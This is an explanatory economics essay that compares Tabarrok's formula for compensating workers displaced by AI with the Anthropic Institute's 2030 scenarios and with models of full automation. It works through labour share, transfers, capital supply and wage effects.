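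A transfer of 5.3 percent of GDP is larger than it sounds. If US GDP grew from $33 trillion at 10 percent a year for ten years, it would reach about $86 trillion in today's prices, and the transfer would be $4.5 trillion a year, a third of today's payroll. But capital income would be about four times its no-AI level, and the transfer would take only an eleventh of that gain. The pessimist's transfer is much smaller in dollars but would take about three-quarters of the owners' gain, so they would probably resist it harder. As long as GDP is no lower than it would have been without AI, the transfer cannot exceed capital's gain, because any income workers lose goes to the owners of capital. Some of that gain has to pay for replacing worn-out chips, though.

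### If pay falls before output rises

Suppose the techno-optimist is right about growth, but the labour share reaches 22.9 percent in year five instead of year ten. GDP would be only 1.46 times its no-AI level, because the extra growth would have had only half as long to compound. The break-even share would be 41.1 percent, so the required transfer would be 18.2 percent of GDP. The same share of today's GDP would be $6 trillion a year. Total labour income would be 44 percent below its no-AI level and 39 percent below its present level.

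The next table shows two versions of this future year by year. In both, growth is 10 percent and the labour share falls in equal steps to 22.9 percent, then stays there.

| Year | Break-even labour share, percent | Transfer if the share takes ten years to fall, percent of GDP | Transfer if it takes five years, percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6 | none | 3.1 |
| 3 | 47.8 | none | 10.1 |
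| 5 | 41.1 | none | 18.2 |
| 7 | 35.4 | 1.3 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 28.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 13 | 22.5 | none | none |

With the slower fall, workers as a group need no help until year six, while with the faster one they need a large transfer almost at once. Tabarrok's calculation does not show this difference, because both versions give 5.3 percent in year ten. With 10 percent growth, total labour income keeps up with the no-AI path only in years when the labour share falls by no more than about 7 percent of its previous value, which in the first year is a drop from 60 to 55.6 percent.

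The labour share may fall below 22.9 percent. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites several models in which, once machines can do all work, the labour share keeps falling steeply as AI becomes better and cheaper.

Late growth is as harmful as early displacement. If growth stays at 2 percent for five years and then jumps to 10 percent, G in year ten is again 1.46, and a labour share of 22.9 percent again requires a transfer of 18.2 percent. Growth from new technologies often does arrive late. Fruits and Stout describe a "J-curve" in which firms spend time and money reorganising around a technology, so measured productivity slows before it accelerates.

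Job losses could also come early. In *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, Wang and Wong (2026) model an economy in which AI learns from workers and replaces them if pay renegotiations fail. In their model, productivity eventually triples and employment falls by 23 percent, with half of the job losses in the first five years.

Tabarrok said in an interview that the AI transition would be slower than "the doomsters" think (Lichtenberg 2026, *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*). He compared AI with the ordinary turnover of jobs, in which US employers create about 5 million jobs a month and eliminate 4.8 million. He may be right, but a slow transition fits the optimist's 4.1 percent growth better than the techno-optimist's 10 percent, which would require firms to adopt AI very quickly.

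### Slower growth with the same displacement

The techno-optimist's small transfer also depends on growth that few economists expect. If growth is slower but the labour share still falls to 22.9 percent by year ten, the transfer rises quickly.

| Annual growth with AI, percent | Break-even labour share, percent | Transfer if the labour share is 22.9 percent, percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 59.4 | 36.5 |
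| 4.1 | 48.9 | 26.0 |
| 7 | 37.2 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 28.2 | 5.3 |
| 12.3 | 22.9 | none |

Tabarrok accepts that redistribution "becomes very difficult" if AI greatly reduces labour's share while growth stays ordinary. The disagreement is over whether that could happen. The formula allows any combination of growth rate and labour share, but in a real economy the same technology affects both.

Heavy displacement would probably bring fast growth, because firms replace people when AI is cheaper, so replacing a great many of them should save a great deal. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* argues that workers would be far better off if AI were much better than people at the jobs it took, because of the effect on prices and on demand for the work AI could not do. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, finds that fully automating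 production would dramatically raise growth and lower the labour share, though wages could still rise or fall.

However, widespread displacement can produce only a small saving. A firm has reason to replace a worker even if AI is only slightly cheaper, and the economy then gains little for each dollar of lost wages.

The outcome in the first row of the table is therefore possible but probably would not last, since AI that could do most paid work would be unlikely to stay nearly as expensive as people. Growth of 7 percent is much easier to imagine, and even that requires a transfer of 14 percent of GDP. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) derives growth and the labour share from the same assumptions about AI, which at least rules out combinations that its modelled economy could not produce.

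Institutions, as well as technology, help determine labour's share. Baker (2026), in *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, points out that US productivity grew by about 3 percent a year between 1947 and 1973, and most people's wages also rose quickly. Baker credits institutions, above all unions, which represented roughly a third of private-sector workers in the 1950s. Fast growth therefore need not lower labour's share, though the machines of that period could do far less of the work than the techno-optimist expects AI to do.

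### The choice of baseline

Tabarrok compares workers' income with what they would have earned without AI. Today's income is a much easier baseline to meet because it leaves out ten years of ordinary wage growth. In the techno-optimist's tenth year, labour income per person is only 1 percent below its present level, so the transfer needed to restore today's pay is 0.2 percent of GDP instead of 5.3 percent. ITIF, a US think tank on technology policy, uses the present as its baseline in a similar calculation of how far the labour share could fall before tax revenue did.

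The no-AI path is the better baseline for judging what AI does to workers, but nobody can observe it. Tabarrok assumes the labour share on that path stays at 60 percent for ten years. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, notes that the share was already falling rapidly before the AI boom. If it would have fallen to 57 percent without AI, the techno-optimist's transfer drops from 5.3 to 3.9 percent of GDP, because AI is responsible for less of the loss.

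The 60 percent figure is also higher than the official US measures. If compensation starts at 49.6 percent of gross domestic income and shrinks in the same proportion, the transfer is 4.4 percent. That is a modest change, as long as the old and new shares use the same measure.

### Losses within the workforce

Tabarrok's formula adds up all workers' incomes as though they belonged to one household. A 19 percent fall in the total could mean that every worker earns 19 percent less, or that about one worker in five earns nothing while the rest earn as much as before.

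Many workers can lose pay even when total labour income rises. In the optimist's case, labour income is 5 percent above its no-AI path. If AI cuts pay by a fifth in occupations that would otherwise have earned a quarter of labour income, the other workers must earn about 13 percent more than they would have without AI. Making up the losses would take 2.4 percent of GDP, but the formula gives a required transfer of zero. Wages also split in the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026), rising faster than GDP for people who are essential to building AI and falling outright for people whom AI can replace.

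In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario for 2030, total labour income is almost exactly what it would be without AI, yet restoring office workers' pay would cost about 9 percent of GDP. Korinek and colleagues consider compensation on that scale for technological change unprecedented.

Eleven days after the first post, Tabarrok replied in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026). He extended the institute's three scenarios to ten years and found that only the mildest required a net transfer to workers as a group. He also argued that 9 percent overstates the problem for office workers, because occupations can shrink without anyone retraining. For example, an accountant retires, and a young person who might have replaced them goes into nursing instead.

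Retirement can shrink an occupation without layoffs, but only slowly. If careers last about forty years, roughly a fortieth of an occupation's workers retire each year, so it can shrink by a quarter in ten years but by only an eighth in five. Tabarrok concedes that retirement and new entrants would have little effect by 2030.

He also offers two precedents for large payments. US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid slaveowners roughly 5 percent of GDP when it abolished slavery. Both are well below 9 percent, and Britain made its payment only once, whereas lost pay has to be replaced every year. The precedents show that governments can find large sums quickly, but they are weak evidence against the claim that 9 percent would be unprecedented.

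Tabarrok's more hopeful idea is to spread the loss of work across everyone through shorter hours. He observes that total hours worked are the same whether 40 percent of workers are unemployed or everyone works a three-day week. Annual working hours in the US fell by about 40 percent between 1870 and today, from nearly 3,000 to about 1,800, without a matching rise in unemployment. He argues that under many scenarios the working week could halve while hourly pay rose above what it would be without AI.

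Higher hourly pay would not necessarily preserve workers' incomes. If the techno-optimist's workers shared the remaining work by halving their hours, and machines kept output the same, they would earn 62 percent more per hour than without AI but take home 19 percent less a year. They would have far more free time, which is worth something but would not replace the lost income. Employers would also have to agree to the shorter hours. Lichtenberg quotes a technology executive at the data company Dun & Bradstreet who had cut an eight-hour job to two hours and wanted "20 hours of work" in return.

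### Swapping payroll taxes for a consumption tax

Part of the transfer could be a tax cut. Federal payroll taxes, which fund social insurance and fall on wages, raise about 6 percent of GDP. Tabarrok proposes cutting them and taxing consumption instead, so that people who live on profits or wealth pay a larger share of taxes.

In the follow-up post, Tabarrok assumes that workers' share of consumption eventually matches their share of GDP. At a labour share of 45 percent, each dollar shifted from the payroll tax to the new tax saves workers a dollar and costs them 45 cents, leaving them 55 cents better off. Shifting 5 percent of GDP would therefore give them 2.75 percent of GDP without raising total revenue.

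The lower the labour share, the more workers gain from each dollar moved. But there are also fewer dollars to move, because payroll taxes shrink along with pay. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn of this more generally, since advanced economies rely mainly on taxing labour and could lose that revenue just when they most need to redistribute. If payroll taxes now take about a tenth of labour income (6 percent of GDP out of 60), abolishing them would give workers

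relief, as a share of GDP = 0.1 × labour share × (1 − labour share)

This is never more than 2.5 percent of GDP, reached when the labour share is 50 percent. It would nearly cover the 2.7 percent of GDP needed in the pessimist's case. In the techno-optimist's case it comes to 1.8 percent of GDP, a third of the required transfer, and in the version where pay falls by year five it covers a tenth. The government could also cut income tax on wages, but covering the techno-optimist's whole transfer this way would mean abolishing taxes that took 30 percent of labour income.

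The relief would probably be smaller at first, because during an investment boom owners put much of their income into data centres instead of spending it. Workers' share of consumption is then larger than their share of GDP, so they pay more of the new tax.

People without wages pay no payroll tax, so they gain nothing from the cut, but they do pay the consumption tax. If it raised prices by 5 percent, someone who had lost a job and was living on $30,000 a year of savings and benefits would need another $1,500 to buy the same things. Many retired people, carers and others outside paid work would be in the same position. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that societies already support such people through unemployment benefits, health care and other programmes, and that more productive technology makes this easier to afford. Tabarrok agrees that the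 unemployed would still need payments. The more AI reduces pay by eliminating jobs rather than by lowering wages, the more of the transfer has to be made through such payments.

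## Three scenarios for 2030 from the Anthropic Institute

The Anthropic Institute published a model in September 2026 that, unlike Tabarrok's formula, derives both growth and the labour share from one set of assumptions about AI. It also separates workers whose jobs AI can do from those whose jobs it cannot. In its extreme scenario, the United States is a third richer at the start of 2030 than it would have been without AI, and workers as a group receive about 1 percent of the gain.

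The institute is part of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and Korinek and colleagues used Claude as a research and writing assistant. Anthropic benefits if people believe that AI will transform the economy, although a company would not normally advertise mass unemployment among office workers. Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios and do not present them as predictions.

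### How the model works

The model divides the economy into tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. Either a worker or a piece of capital performs each one, and AI counts as capital. Six assumptions make up a scenario:

1. AI can affect some share of all tasks. These tasks all belong to management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62.4 percent of workers. ("Office workers" is a convenient name for this group, but it also includes teachers, registered nurses and shop assistants.)
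2. Firms use AI for only part of the work it could affect, because adoption takes time.
3. AI lowers the cost of each task it is used for by some percentage.
4. In part of this work AI replaces the worker (automation), and in the rest it makes the worker faster (augmentation).
5. For every hundred tasks that AI automates, some number of new tasks appear for people, such as checking how well an AI system sorts patients by urgency.
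6. Displaced office workers take time to find other jobs, and pay in their old occupations falls only gradually.

| Assumption, percent | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 14 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Part of that work done with AI | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| All work done with AI | 1.4 | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| Fall in cost per task | 26–36 | 26 | 36 | 55 |
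| AI's work that is automation | – | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| New tasks per hundred automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |

The third row is the product of the first two. It implies that the extreme scenario requires AI's share of work to increase twentyfold in three and a half years. Jack Clark, the Anthropic cofounder who leads the institute, expects AI to become very good but to enter the economy "more slowly", according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026).

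The starting values come partly from Anthropic's records of how people use Claude at work. State of AI's *Anthropic Modeled the Future AI Economy* (2026) calls these probably the best data available but objects that nobody outside the company can audit them. The assumed time savings are cautious compared with Anthropic's earlier estimate, based on Claude conversations, that people finished tasks about five times as fast. Even the extreme scenario only slightly more than doubles their productivity.

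### What moves the average wage

Dividing total labour income by the number of people in work gives the average wage:

average wage = output per worker × labour share

In the substantial scenario, output per worker is about 9 percent higher than without AI, but the labour share is 56.1 percent instead of 60 percent. As a result, the average wage is 2.1 percent higher.

To explain why pay rises or falls, Korinek and colleagues derive an approximation:

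rise in average wage ≈ m × d × a − (capital share ÷ labour share) × rise in rental rate

Here m is the share of tasks that AI can affect, d is the part of that work done with AI, and a is the gain per task. The rental rate is the yearly cost of using capital, including the owner's return and the wear on the equipment. The first term, from Hulten's theorem, is the wage rise workers would get if capital cost no more than before. The second term is the part they lose because capital has become more expensive.

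Korinek and colleagues work through the substantial scenario as an example. They measure gains in logarithms, so a gain of 0.45 means a task costs 36 percent less.

0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.054

If the rental rate of capital stayed the same, the average wage would rise by about 5.5 percent. But running AI takes a lot of capital, and the extra demand raises the rental rate by 4.6 percent, or 0.045 in logarithms.

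0.054 − (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 0.045 = 0.024

That leaves a rise of about 2.4 percent. The exact equations give 1.9 percent, and the full simulation, which adds unemployment, gives 2.1.

The number of tasks that workers lose does not appear in the equation and affects the average wage only through the rental rate of capital. When AI takes over a task, the whole wage for that task becomes a payment for capital, however little the firm saves, and the economy needs more capital. If investors supply it readily, the rental rate hardly changes and workers keep most of the productivity gain. Otherwise, the owners of existing capital can charge more.

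### Results for 2030

| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, trillions of 2025 dollars | 34.1 | 36.3 | 44.4 |
| Labour share, percent | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Unemployment, all workers, percent | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Unemployment, office workers, percent | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| **Percent difference from the no-AI path** | | | |
| GDP | +1.6 | +8.3 | +32.4 |
| Total labour income | +0.6 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
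| Capital income | +3.1 | +18.9 | +81.4 |
| Office workers' wage bill | −0.3 | −4.6 | −31.0 |
| Office workers' average wage | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Other workers' average wage | +1.1 | +5.9 | +33.6 |

The dollar figures come from the web page that accompanies the paper, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*. They imply that GDP would be about $33.5 trillion without AI. Unemployment without AI would be 3.8 percent overall and 2.9 percent among office workers.

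Total labour income rises in all three scenarios, but workers' share of the added output shrinks from about 22 percent in the modest scenario to 10 percent in the substantial one and 1 percent in the extreme one. The scenarios with more capable AI also assume more automation, fewer new tasks and harder job searches, so the table does not isolate the effect of better AI on that share.

The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so employment and wage data from 2026 are little help in judging which is closest to the truth.

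### The extreme scenario

By 2030, GDP in this scenario is growing at 15.4 percent a year. Output is about $10.9 trillion higher than without AI, and almost all of the increase goes to the owners of capital. Workers as a group earn only about $0.1 trillion more.

Within that nearly unchanged total, about $4 trillion a year moves from office workers to other workers. Office employment is 21.5 percent lower than in mid-2026, and those who keep their jobs earn 11.5 percent less than they would have without AI. Other workers' wage bill rises by about half. AI cannot do their work, but cheaper office work increases demand for what they do. Anthropic gives the example of construction, where faster designs and permits would lead to more projects and more work for builders.

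Office workers cannot easily move to the jobs where the money is going. In normal times, about one in seven people who find a job switch between office work and other work. The extreme scenario assumes that an unemployed office worker's search for other work is only 4 percent as effective as that of someone with experience in it, compared with 17 percent in normal times. The 4 percent figure is a guess, because AI has not yet displaced enough people for anyone to measure it.

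The average wage is nevertheless 9.7 percent higher, because it covers only people with jobs. Employment is about 8 percent lower, so total wages are only slightly higher.

Restoring office workers' income to its no-AI path would take about 9 percent of GDP. Without AI, labour income would be 60 percent of GDP, and the model gives office workers 62.4 percent of that. They lose 31 percent of it, and GDP is 1.324 times as large, so

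required transfer = 0.60 × 0.624 × 0.31 ÷ 1.324 = 0.088

The transfer is $3.9 trillion a year, which Korinek and colleagues compare to Social Security and Medicare combined. Capital owners could cover it, because their income rises by $10.9 trillion. About $3.3 trillion of that would replace worn-out equipment, at the model's depreciation rate of 5 percent, and the transfer would take roughly half of the rest. Capital owners would pay less if builders and electricians, who also gain, paid part of it.

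Korinek and colleagues write that the rest of the economy would still be "more than 20 percent ahead" after compensating office workers. By their own numbers, it would be about 50 percent ahead. They seem to have subtracted the office workers' loss from the rise in GDP, which is already net of that loss. Once office workers are back at their no-AI income, everyone else shares the whole $10.9 trillion rise.

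The 9 percent figure also depends on how fast pay adjusts. The main version assumes that office pay closes half of the gap to the level at which everyone would have a job each year. State of AI concludes from the alternatives that the size of the loss "barely moves" and only its form changes, but multiplying pay by employment shows otherwise:

| How office pay adjusts | Office pay, percent | Office unemployment, percent | Office wage bill, percent | Transfer, percent of GDP |
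|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | −42.2 | 2.6 | −43 | 12 |
| Half the gap each year | −11.5 | 17.9 | −31 | 9 |
| A tenth of the gap each year | +2.8 | 24.0 | −26 | 8 |

Office workers lose the least in total when pay hardly falls for those who still have jobs. But that loss is concentrated among the quarter who have no job, so a government would have to pay far more to each person it compensated.

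The model probably understates office workers' part of the national wage bill, because it assumes that they earn the same as everyone else before AI arrives, when managers and professionals earn more than average. If office workers received 70 percent of all pay instead of 62.4 percent, the transfer would be about 10 percent of GDP. But starting from the official labour share instead of 60 percent would make the transfer smaller.

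### New tasks for workers

The extreme scenario assumes that AI creates no new work for people, although past automation did. According to research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, cited by Korinek and colleagues, the United States gained roughly as many new tasks as it automated between 1947 and 1987, but about half as many from then until 2017.

This assumption has a large effect. If fifty new tasks appear for every hundred automated in the extreme scenario, solving the paper's equations while ignoring unemployment gives a labour share of about 55 percent instead of 45. Workers would be better off, with an average wage about 16 percent higher than without AI, instead of 7 percent. GDP would gain about 26 percent instead of 43, because people would do work that capital would otherwise have done.

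*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes a different model with a similar result. Workers' share of income settles at about 40 percent if no new tasks appear and about 60 percent if new tasks fully offset automation. Output is again somewhat lower when workers' share is higher.

Nobody knows what the ratio will be for AI. History is a weak guide, because earlier machines could not also learn the new tasks. A person may take a job checking an AI system's work and then lose it to another AI system.

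### Why the supply of capital decides the result

The elasticity of capital supply is the percentage by which the capital stock grows when the rental rate rises by 1 percent. Korinek and colleagues set it at 3 and also tried other values. All figures in the table are percentage differences from the no-AI path.

| Elasticity of capital supply | Substantial: average wage | Substantial: labour income | Extreme: GDP | Extreme: average wage | Extreme: labour income |
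|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (scarce capital) | −1.6 | −2.3 | +21.3 | −9.2 | −17 |
| 3 (main version) | +2.1 | +1.4 | +32.4 | +9.7 | +0.5 |
| 6 | +3.7 | +2.7 | +37.2 | +18.3 | +7 |
| Perfectly elastic | +5.6 | +4.5 | +43.3 | +30.1 | +17 |

(Outside the main version, the labour income figures are GDP multiplied by the labour share.)

The paper's best-known finding is that workers' total income in the extreme scenario is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, but this is a coincidence of setting the elasticity at 3. Tabarrok takes the finding as confirmation that a lower labour share need not mean lower labour income. A lower share can equally mean a 17 percent loss of labour income. With an elasticity of 1, his formula implies that workers as a group would need a transfer of 8.3 percent of GDP.

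Caselli and Manning proved in *Robot Arithmetic* (2017) that better technology of any kind, whether it helps workers or replaces them, must raise the average real wage under four conditions: doubling all inputs doubles output, markets are competitive, the interest rate stays constant, and investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Some workers can still lose badly, but all of them gain if people can move freely between occupations.

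The proof is short when there is only one kind of good and one kind of worker. Whatever output does not pay for capital goes to wages:

total wages = output − (interest rate + depreciation rate) × capital

Better technology raises output. Firms then add capital, but only until the last unit earns just what it costs, so the added capital takes nothing from workers. The owners of older capital cannot charge more either, because anyone can build a new machine at the same cost as before. The gain must therefore go to labour, which is in fixed supply. According to Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019), the economist Herbert Simon published a simpler version of this argument in 1965.

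If the interest rate rises, the proof fails in a specific way:

change in total wages = gain from technology − capital × rise in interest rate

These are the same two terms as in the Anthropic Institute's wage equation. The second can be large because the model's capital stock is worth about 3.5 times annual GDP, so each extra percentage point of return on it costs workers about 3.5 percent of GDP. In the extreme scenario, the return after depreciation rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent, or to 10.3 percent if capital is scarce.

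Caselli and Manning saw no clear reason why technology would raise interest rates. The economist Ben Moll offered one in a comment on the Digitopoly post. Households need a higher return before they will save more, so the supply of capital is not perfectly elastic. Korinek and colleagues took their supply curve from the resulting paper by Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Restrepo, whose own estimate corresponds to an elasticity of about 6 after decades of adjustment. In *The Labour Market Impact of New Technology*, Manning concludes that technology hurts workers in such cases because there is too little investment, not too much.

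The choice of 3 seems generous for a period of less than four years. Korinek and colleagues admit that it is higher than past saving rates would allow. They justify it by arguing that AI runs mostly on computing equipment, which investors around the world finance and firms can build in a year or two. But the extreme scenario requires 56 percent more capital than the no-AI path. With a capital stock of 3.5 times GDP, that is about $66 trillion, or $19 trillion a year from mid-2026 to the start of 2030, more than half of annual GDP. Even the version with scarce capital requires $39 trillion.

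If foreign investors supply part of the money, as the model allows, part of the capital income would leave the country, out of reach of most American taxes. Interest rates may also be higher than the model predicts, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. Korinek and colleagues leave this effect out but say it could raise the return to capital substantially.

All of this implies lower wages than in the main version. However, the model fixes in advance how much work AI takes over, so a chip shortage makes capital more expensive without slowing displacement. In practice, a shortage would probably slow displacement too. That makes the worst case in the table, which combines extreme automation with scarce capital, less likely than it looks, and it makes the extreme scenario as a whole hard to reach by 2030.

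### So-so automation

Workers can also lose without extreme AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" for automation that displaces workers but improves productivity only modestly.

In a footnote, Korinek and colleagues model a case in which GDP rises but total labour income falls. AI is as capable, as widely used and as productive as in the substantial scenario, but 90 percent of its work is automation instead of 75 percent, no new tasks appear, changing jobs is as hard as in the extreme scenario, and the elasticity of capital supply is 1. GDP in 2030 is then 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, while total labour income is lower by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP. Restoring office workers' income would take a transfer equal to 84 percent of the gain in GDP.

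| Change from the no-AI path | Percent of no-AI GDP | Trillions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | +7.2 | +2.4 |
| Office workers' income | −6.0 | −2.0 |
| Other workers' income | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| Capital income | +11.5 | +3.9 |

The second row is 84 percent of the first, and the last two follow by subtraction.

Compensation in such a case would take a little under half of what the winners gain. Korinek and colleagues say it would consume most of the gains, which is misleading for the same reason as comparing added output with lost wages in the one-firm example. The people who gain, mainly owners of capital, receive 13.2 percent of no-AI GDP between them, because they get both the added output and the office workers' lost income. Paying 6 percent would leave them with 7.2 percent, equal to all the added output, before the cost of wear on the extra equipment. In the extreme scenario, compensation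 would take about a quarter of their gains.

What makes this case worrying is how ordinary it is. The AI in it is not bad, since it cuts the cost of a task by 36 percent. The loss comes from how firms use it and from the shortage of capital. A second approximation in the paper gives the elasticity of capital supply above which AI raises the average wage:

threshold ≈ [capital share − σ + ψ × ((1 − ρ) ÷ a − (1 − σ))] ÷ labour share

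In this formula, ψ is the part of AI's work that is automation, ρ is the number of new tasks per automated task, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which the model sets at 0.5. For the substantial scenario, the threshold is

[0.4 − 0.5 + 0.75 × (0.75 ÷ 0.45 − 0.5)] ÷ 0.6 = 1.3

and for the footnote's case it is

[0.4 − 0.5 + 0.9 × (1 ÷ 0.45 − 0.5)] ÷ 0.6 = 2.4

The main version's elasticity of 3 is well above the first threshold but only slightly above the second. If AI saved 30 percent of a task's cost instead of 36, with everything else in the footnote unchanged, that threshold would rise above 3.

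State of AI argues that this case is closer to current use of AI than the three main scenarios are, but the evidence is mixed. In Anthropic's records, people hand over the whole task in about half of their use of the Claude app and in about three-quarters of use through the programming interface that companies build on. Both shares are below 90 percent, though use through the interface is moving firms' own software towards that level.

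### What US adults expect

To see which scenario is closest to public expectations, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. The questions covered what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, how much time it saves, whether it will work alone, and how long displaced workers will need to find a new occupation. They then put the answers into the model, as respondents did not forecast GDP or wages directly.

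The median respondent expected AI to match skilled professionals by 2030 on six of eight tasks in a list that ranged from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The median respondent also expected people to use AI for 40 percent of what it can do, about half of that use to be automation, and a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a job. Among the 3,259 people who answered every question, the median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path and unemployment of 4.6 percent, which is very close to the substantial scenario. About a tenth of respondents hold views that fit the extreme scenario, according to Anthropic's web page.

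Two features of the survey weaken this match. Respondents estimated time savings from today's AI, but the model applies their answers to 2030. Office workers also expected AI to be able to do only 27 percent of their own work by 2030, while their answers about the eight tasks implied 71 percent. At 27 percent, AI could affect about 17 percent of all tasks, less than in even the modest scenario.

### What the model leaves out

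Korinek and colleagues acknowledge their model's omissions. It leaves out the harm to firms when laid-off people spend less, which could deepen the losses. It also has no recessions, financial crises or policy responses. Displaced office workers who find other work immediately earn the full wage there, although studies of past layoffs found that re-employed people took pay cuts of 10 to 20 percent. This understates the losses. The model also treats chips and buildings as one kind of capital that loses 5 percent of its value a year, which is too little if much of the new capital is short-lived chips.

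Anthropic asked economists including Acemoglu, David Autor and Emi Nakamura to comment on a draft, without asking them to endorse it, and published a list of unresolved criticisms. Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, since cheaper office work might lead customers to buy much more of it. This objection, if correct, would undercut the division between winners and losers. Some regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because the model leaves out research that improves AI itself.

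Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030* mocks the model for having no scenario in which AI kills everyone, a risk that people at Anthropic discuss publicly. Korinek and colleagues list catastrophic risks among their omissions, but a wage estimate would be of little use in such a catastrophe.

Robotics is the model's most important omission for the question of lost pay. The model assumes that AI affects only office work, and Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for that reason. In the extreme scenario, the 34 percent rise in pay for builders, drivers and cooks depends on machines remaining unable to do their jobs. Without that rise, total labour income would fall by several trillion dollars a year instead of staying nearly unchanged.

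## An economy in which machines can do all work

The Anthropic Institute's model ends in 2030 and assumes that AI cannot do physical work. Other economists have considered the extreme case, in which machines can do every job. The labour share might fall to zero there, but wages need not fall if output grows fast enough.

### The elasticity of substitution

Suppose that machines (M) and labour (L) are the only inputs, and that together they produce

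Y = [b × M^ρ + (1 − b) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here b is the weight of machines in production and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If the cost of a machine falls by 1 percent relative to the wage, firms use σ percent more machines per worker. When σ is close to zero, machines and workers are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. When σ is infinite, machines can replace workers at a fixed rate, however many machines there already are.

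If each input earns what its last unit adds to output, then

machine income ÷ labour income = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × (M ÷ L)^ρ

wage = (1 − b) × (Y ÷ L)^(1/σ)

When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so adding machines shifts income from workers to machine owners. When σ is below 1, the price of using a machine falls faster than the number of machines rises, so the labour share rises. The next table shows the effect of a hundredfold increase in machines when the number of workers stays the same and the labour share starts at 60 percent.

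| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output, multiple of its starting level | Labour share, percent | Wage, multiple of its starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 99 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 60 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 21 | 13 | 4.6 |
| Infinite | 41 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The wage does not fall in any row because, when there are only two inputs and doubling both doubles output, adding more of one never makes the other less valuable. Wages can still fall if machines take over more kinds of task (a rise in b), as in the so-so automation of the previous section, or if a third input is scarce.

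### The band where wages rise and the labour share falls

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, has a third input. Firms combine physical capital (K), such as buildings and ordinary equipment, with hours of work (H) and AI capital (a), whose productivity is φ:

Y = K^α × [H^ρ + (φ × a)^ρ]^((1−α)/ρ)

Let s be AI's share of what labour and AI earn together. If AI capital grows by 1 percent while physical capital and hours stay fixed, the percentage changes are

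output: (1 − α) × s

labour share: −ρ × s

wage: (1 − α − ρ) × s

AI raises output per worker but lowers the labour share whenever σ is above 1, and the wage effect is the sum of these two effects. The wage falls only when σ is above 1/α, which is about 3 if physical capital earns a third of output. When σ is between 1 and 3, AI raises wages while lowering the labour share.

Yango sets σ at 2, so ρ is 0.5, and has AI earning 20.6 percent of the combined income. With 10 percent more AI capital,

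output: 10 × 0.67 × 0.206 = +1.38 percent

labour share: 10 × −0.5 × 0.206 = −1.03 percent

wage: 10 × 0.17 × 0.206 = +0.35 percent

In a $33 trillion economy, that would be about $455 billion of extra output, of which workers would get about $60 billion. If σ were 5 and AI's share were the same, output would rise by the same amount, but wages would fall by 0.27 percent.

Yango considers an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 3 implausible, because most estimates lie between 0.4 and 0.7 and the highest one cited is about 1.3. But those estimates are for machines that needed people to run them, so they are weak evidence about machines that can do everything people can, for which the elasticity would presumably be much higher.

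The threshold also depends on keeping physical capital fixed. If firms could add buildings and equipment at the same cost as before, a 1 percent rise in AI capital would raise wages by s ÷ σ percent, which is positive for any finite σ. Wages fall beyond the threshold because more and more AI has to share the same buildings and equipment. (The supply of capital mattered for the same reason in the Anthropic Institute's scenarios.)

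### Why wages would follow the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a result similar to the bottom row of the first table without assuming it. Restrepo starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as knowing how to do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing power, or compute. This includes physical work, since computers can control machines. Restrepo also assumes that compute keeps growing without limit.

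Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Food and energy production are likely examples. If only people did such work, its quantity would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until automating it was worth the compute. All bottleneck work therefore ends up automated. People may keep some "supplementary" work that growth does not depend on, such as crafts or hospitality.

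Suppose that a day's translation takes an AI system 1,000 units of compute, and that each unit would produce 20 cents of output if used elsewhere. A translator who does the work frees compute worth $200. No employer will pay more than that, because the AI would be cheaper. Pay will not stay below it either, because a firm that hired a translator for $150 would gain $50, and other firms would bid for the same person. So

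wage = compute needed to do the same work × value of a unit of compute

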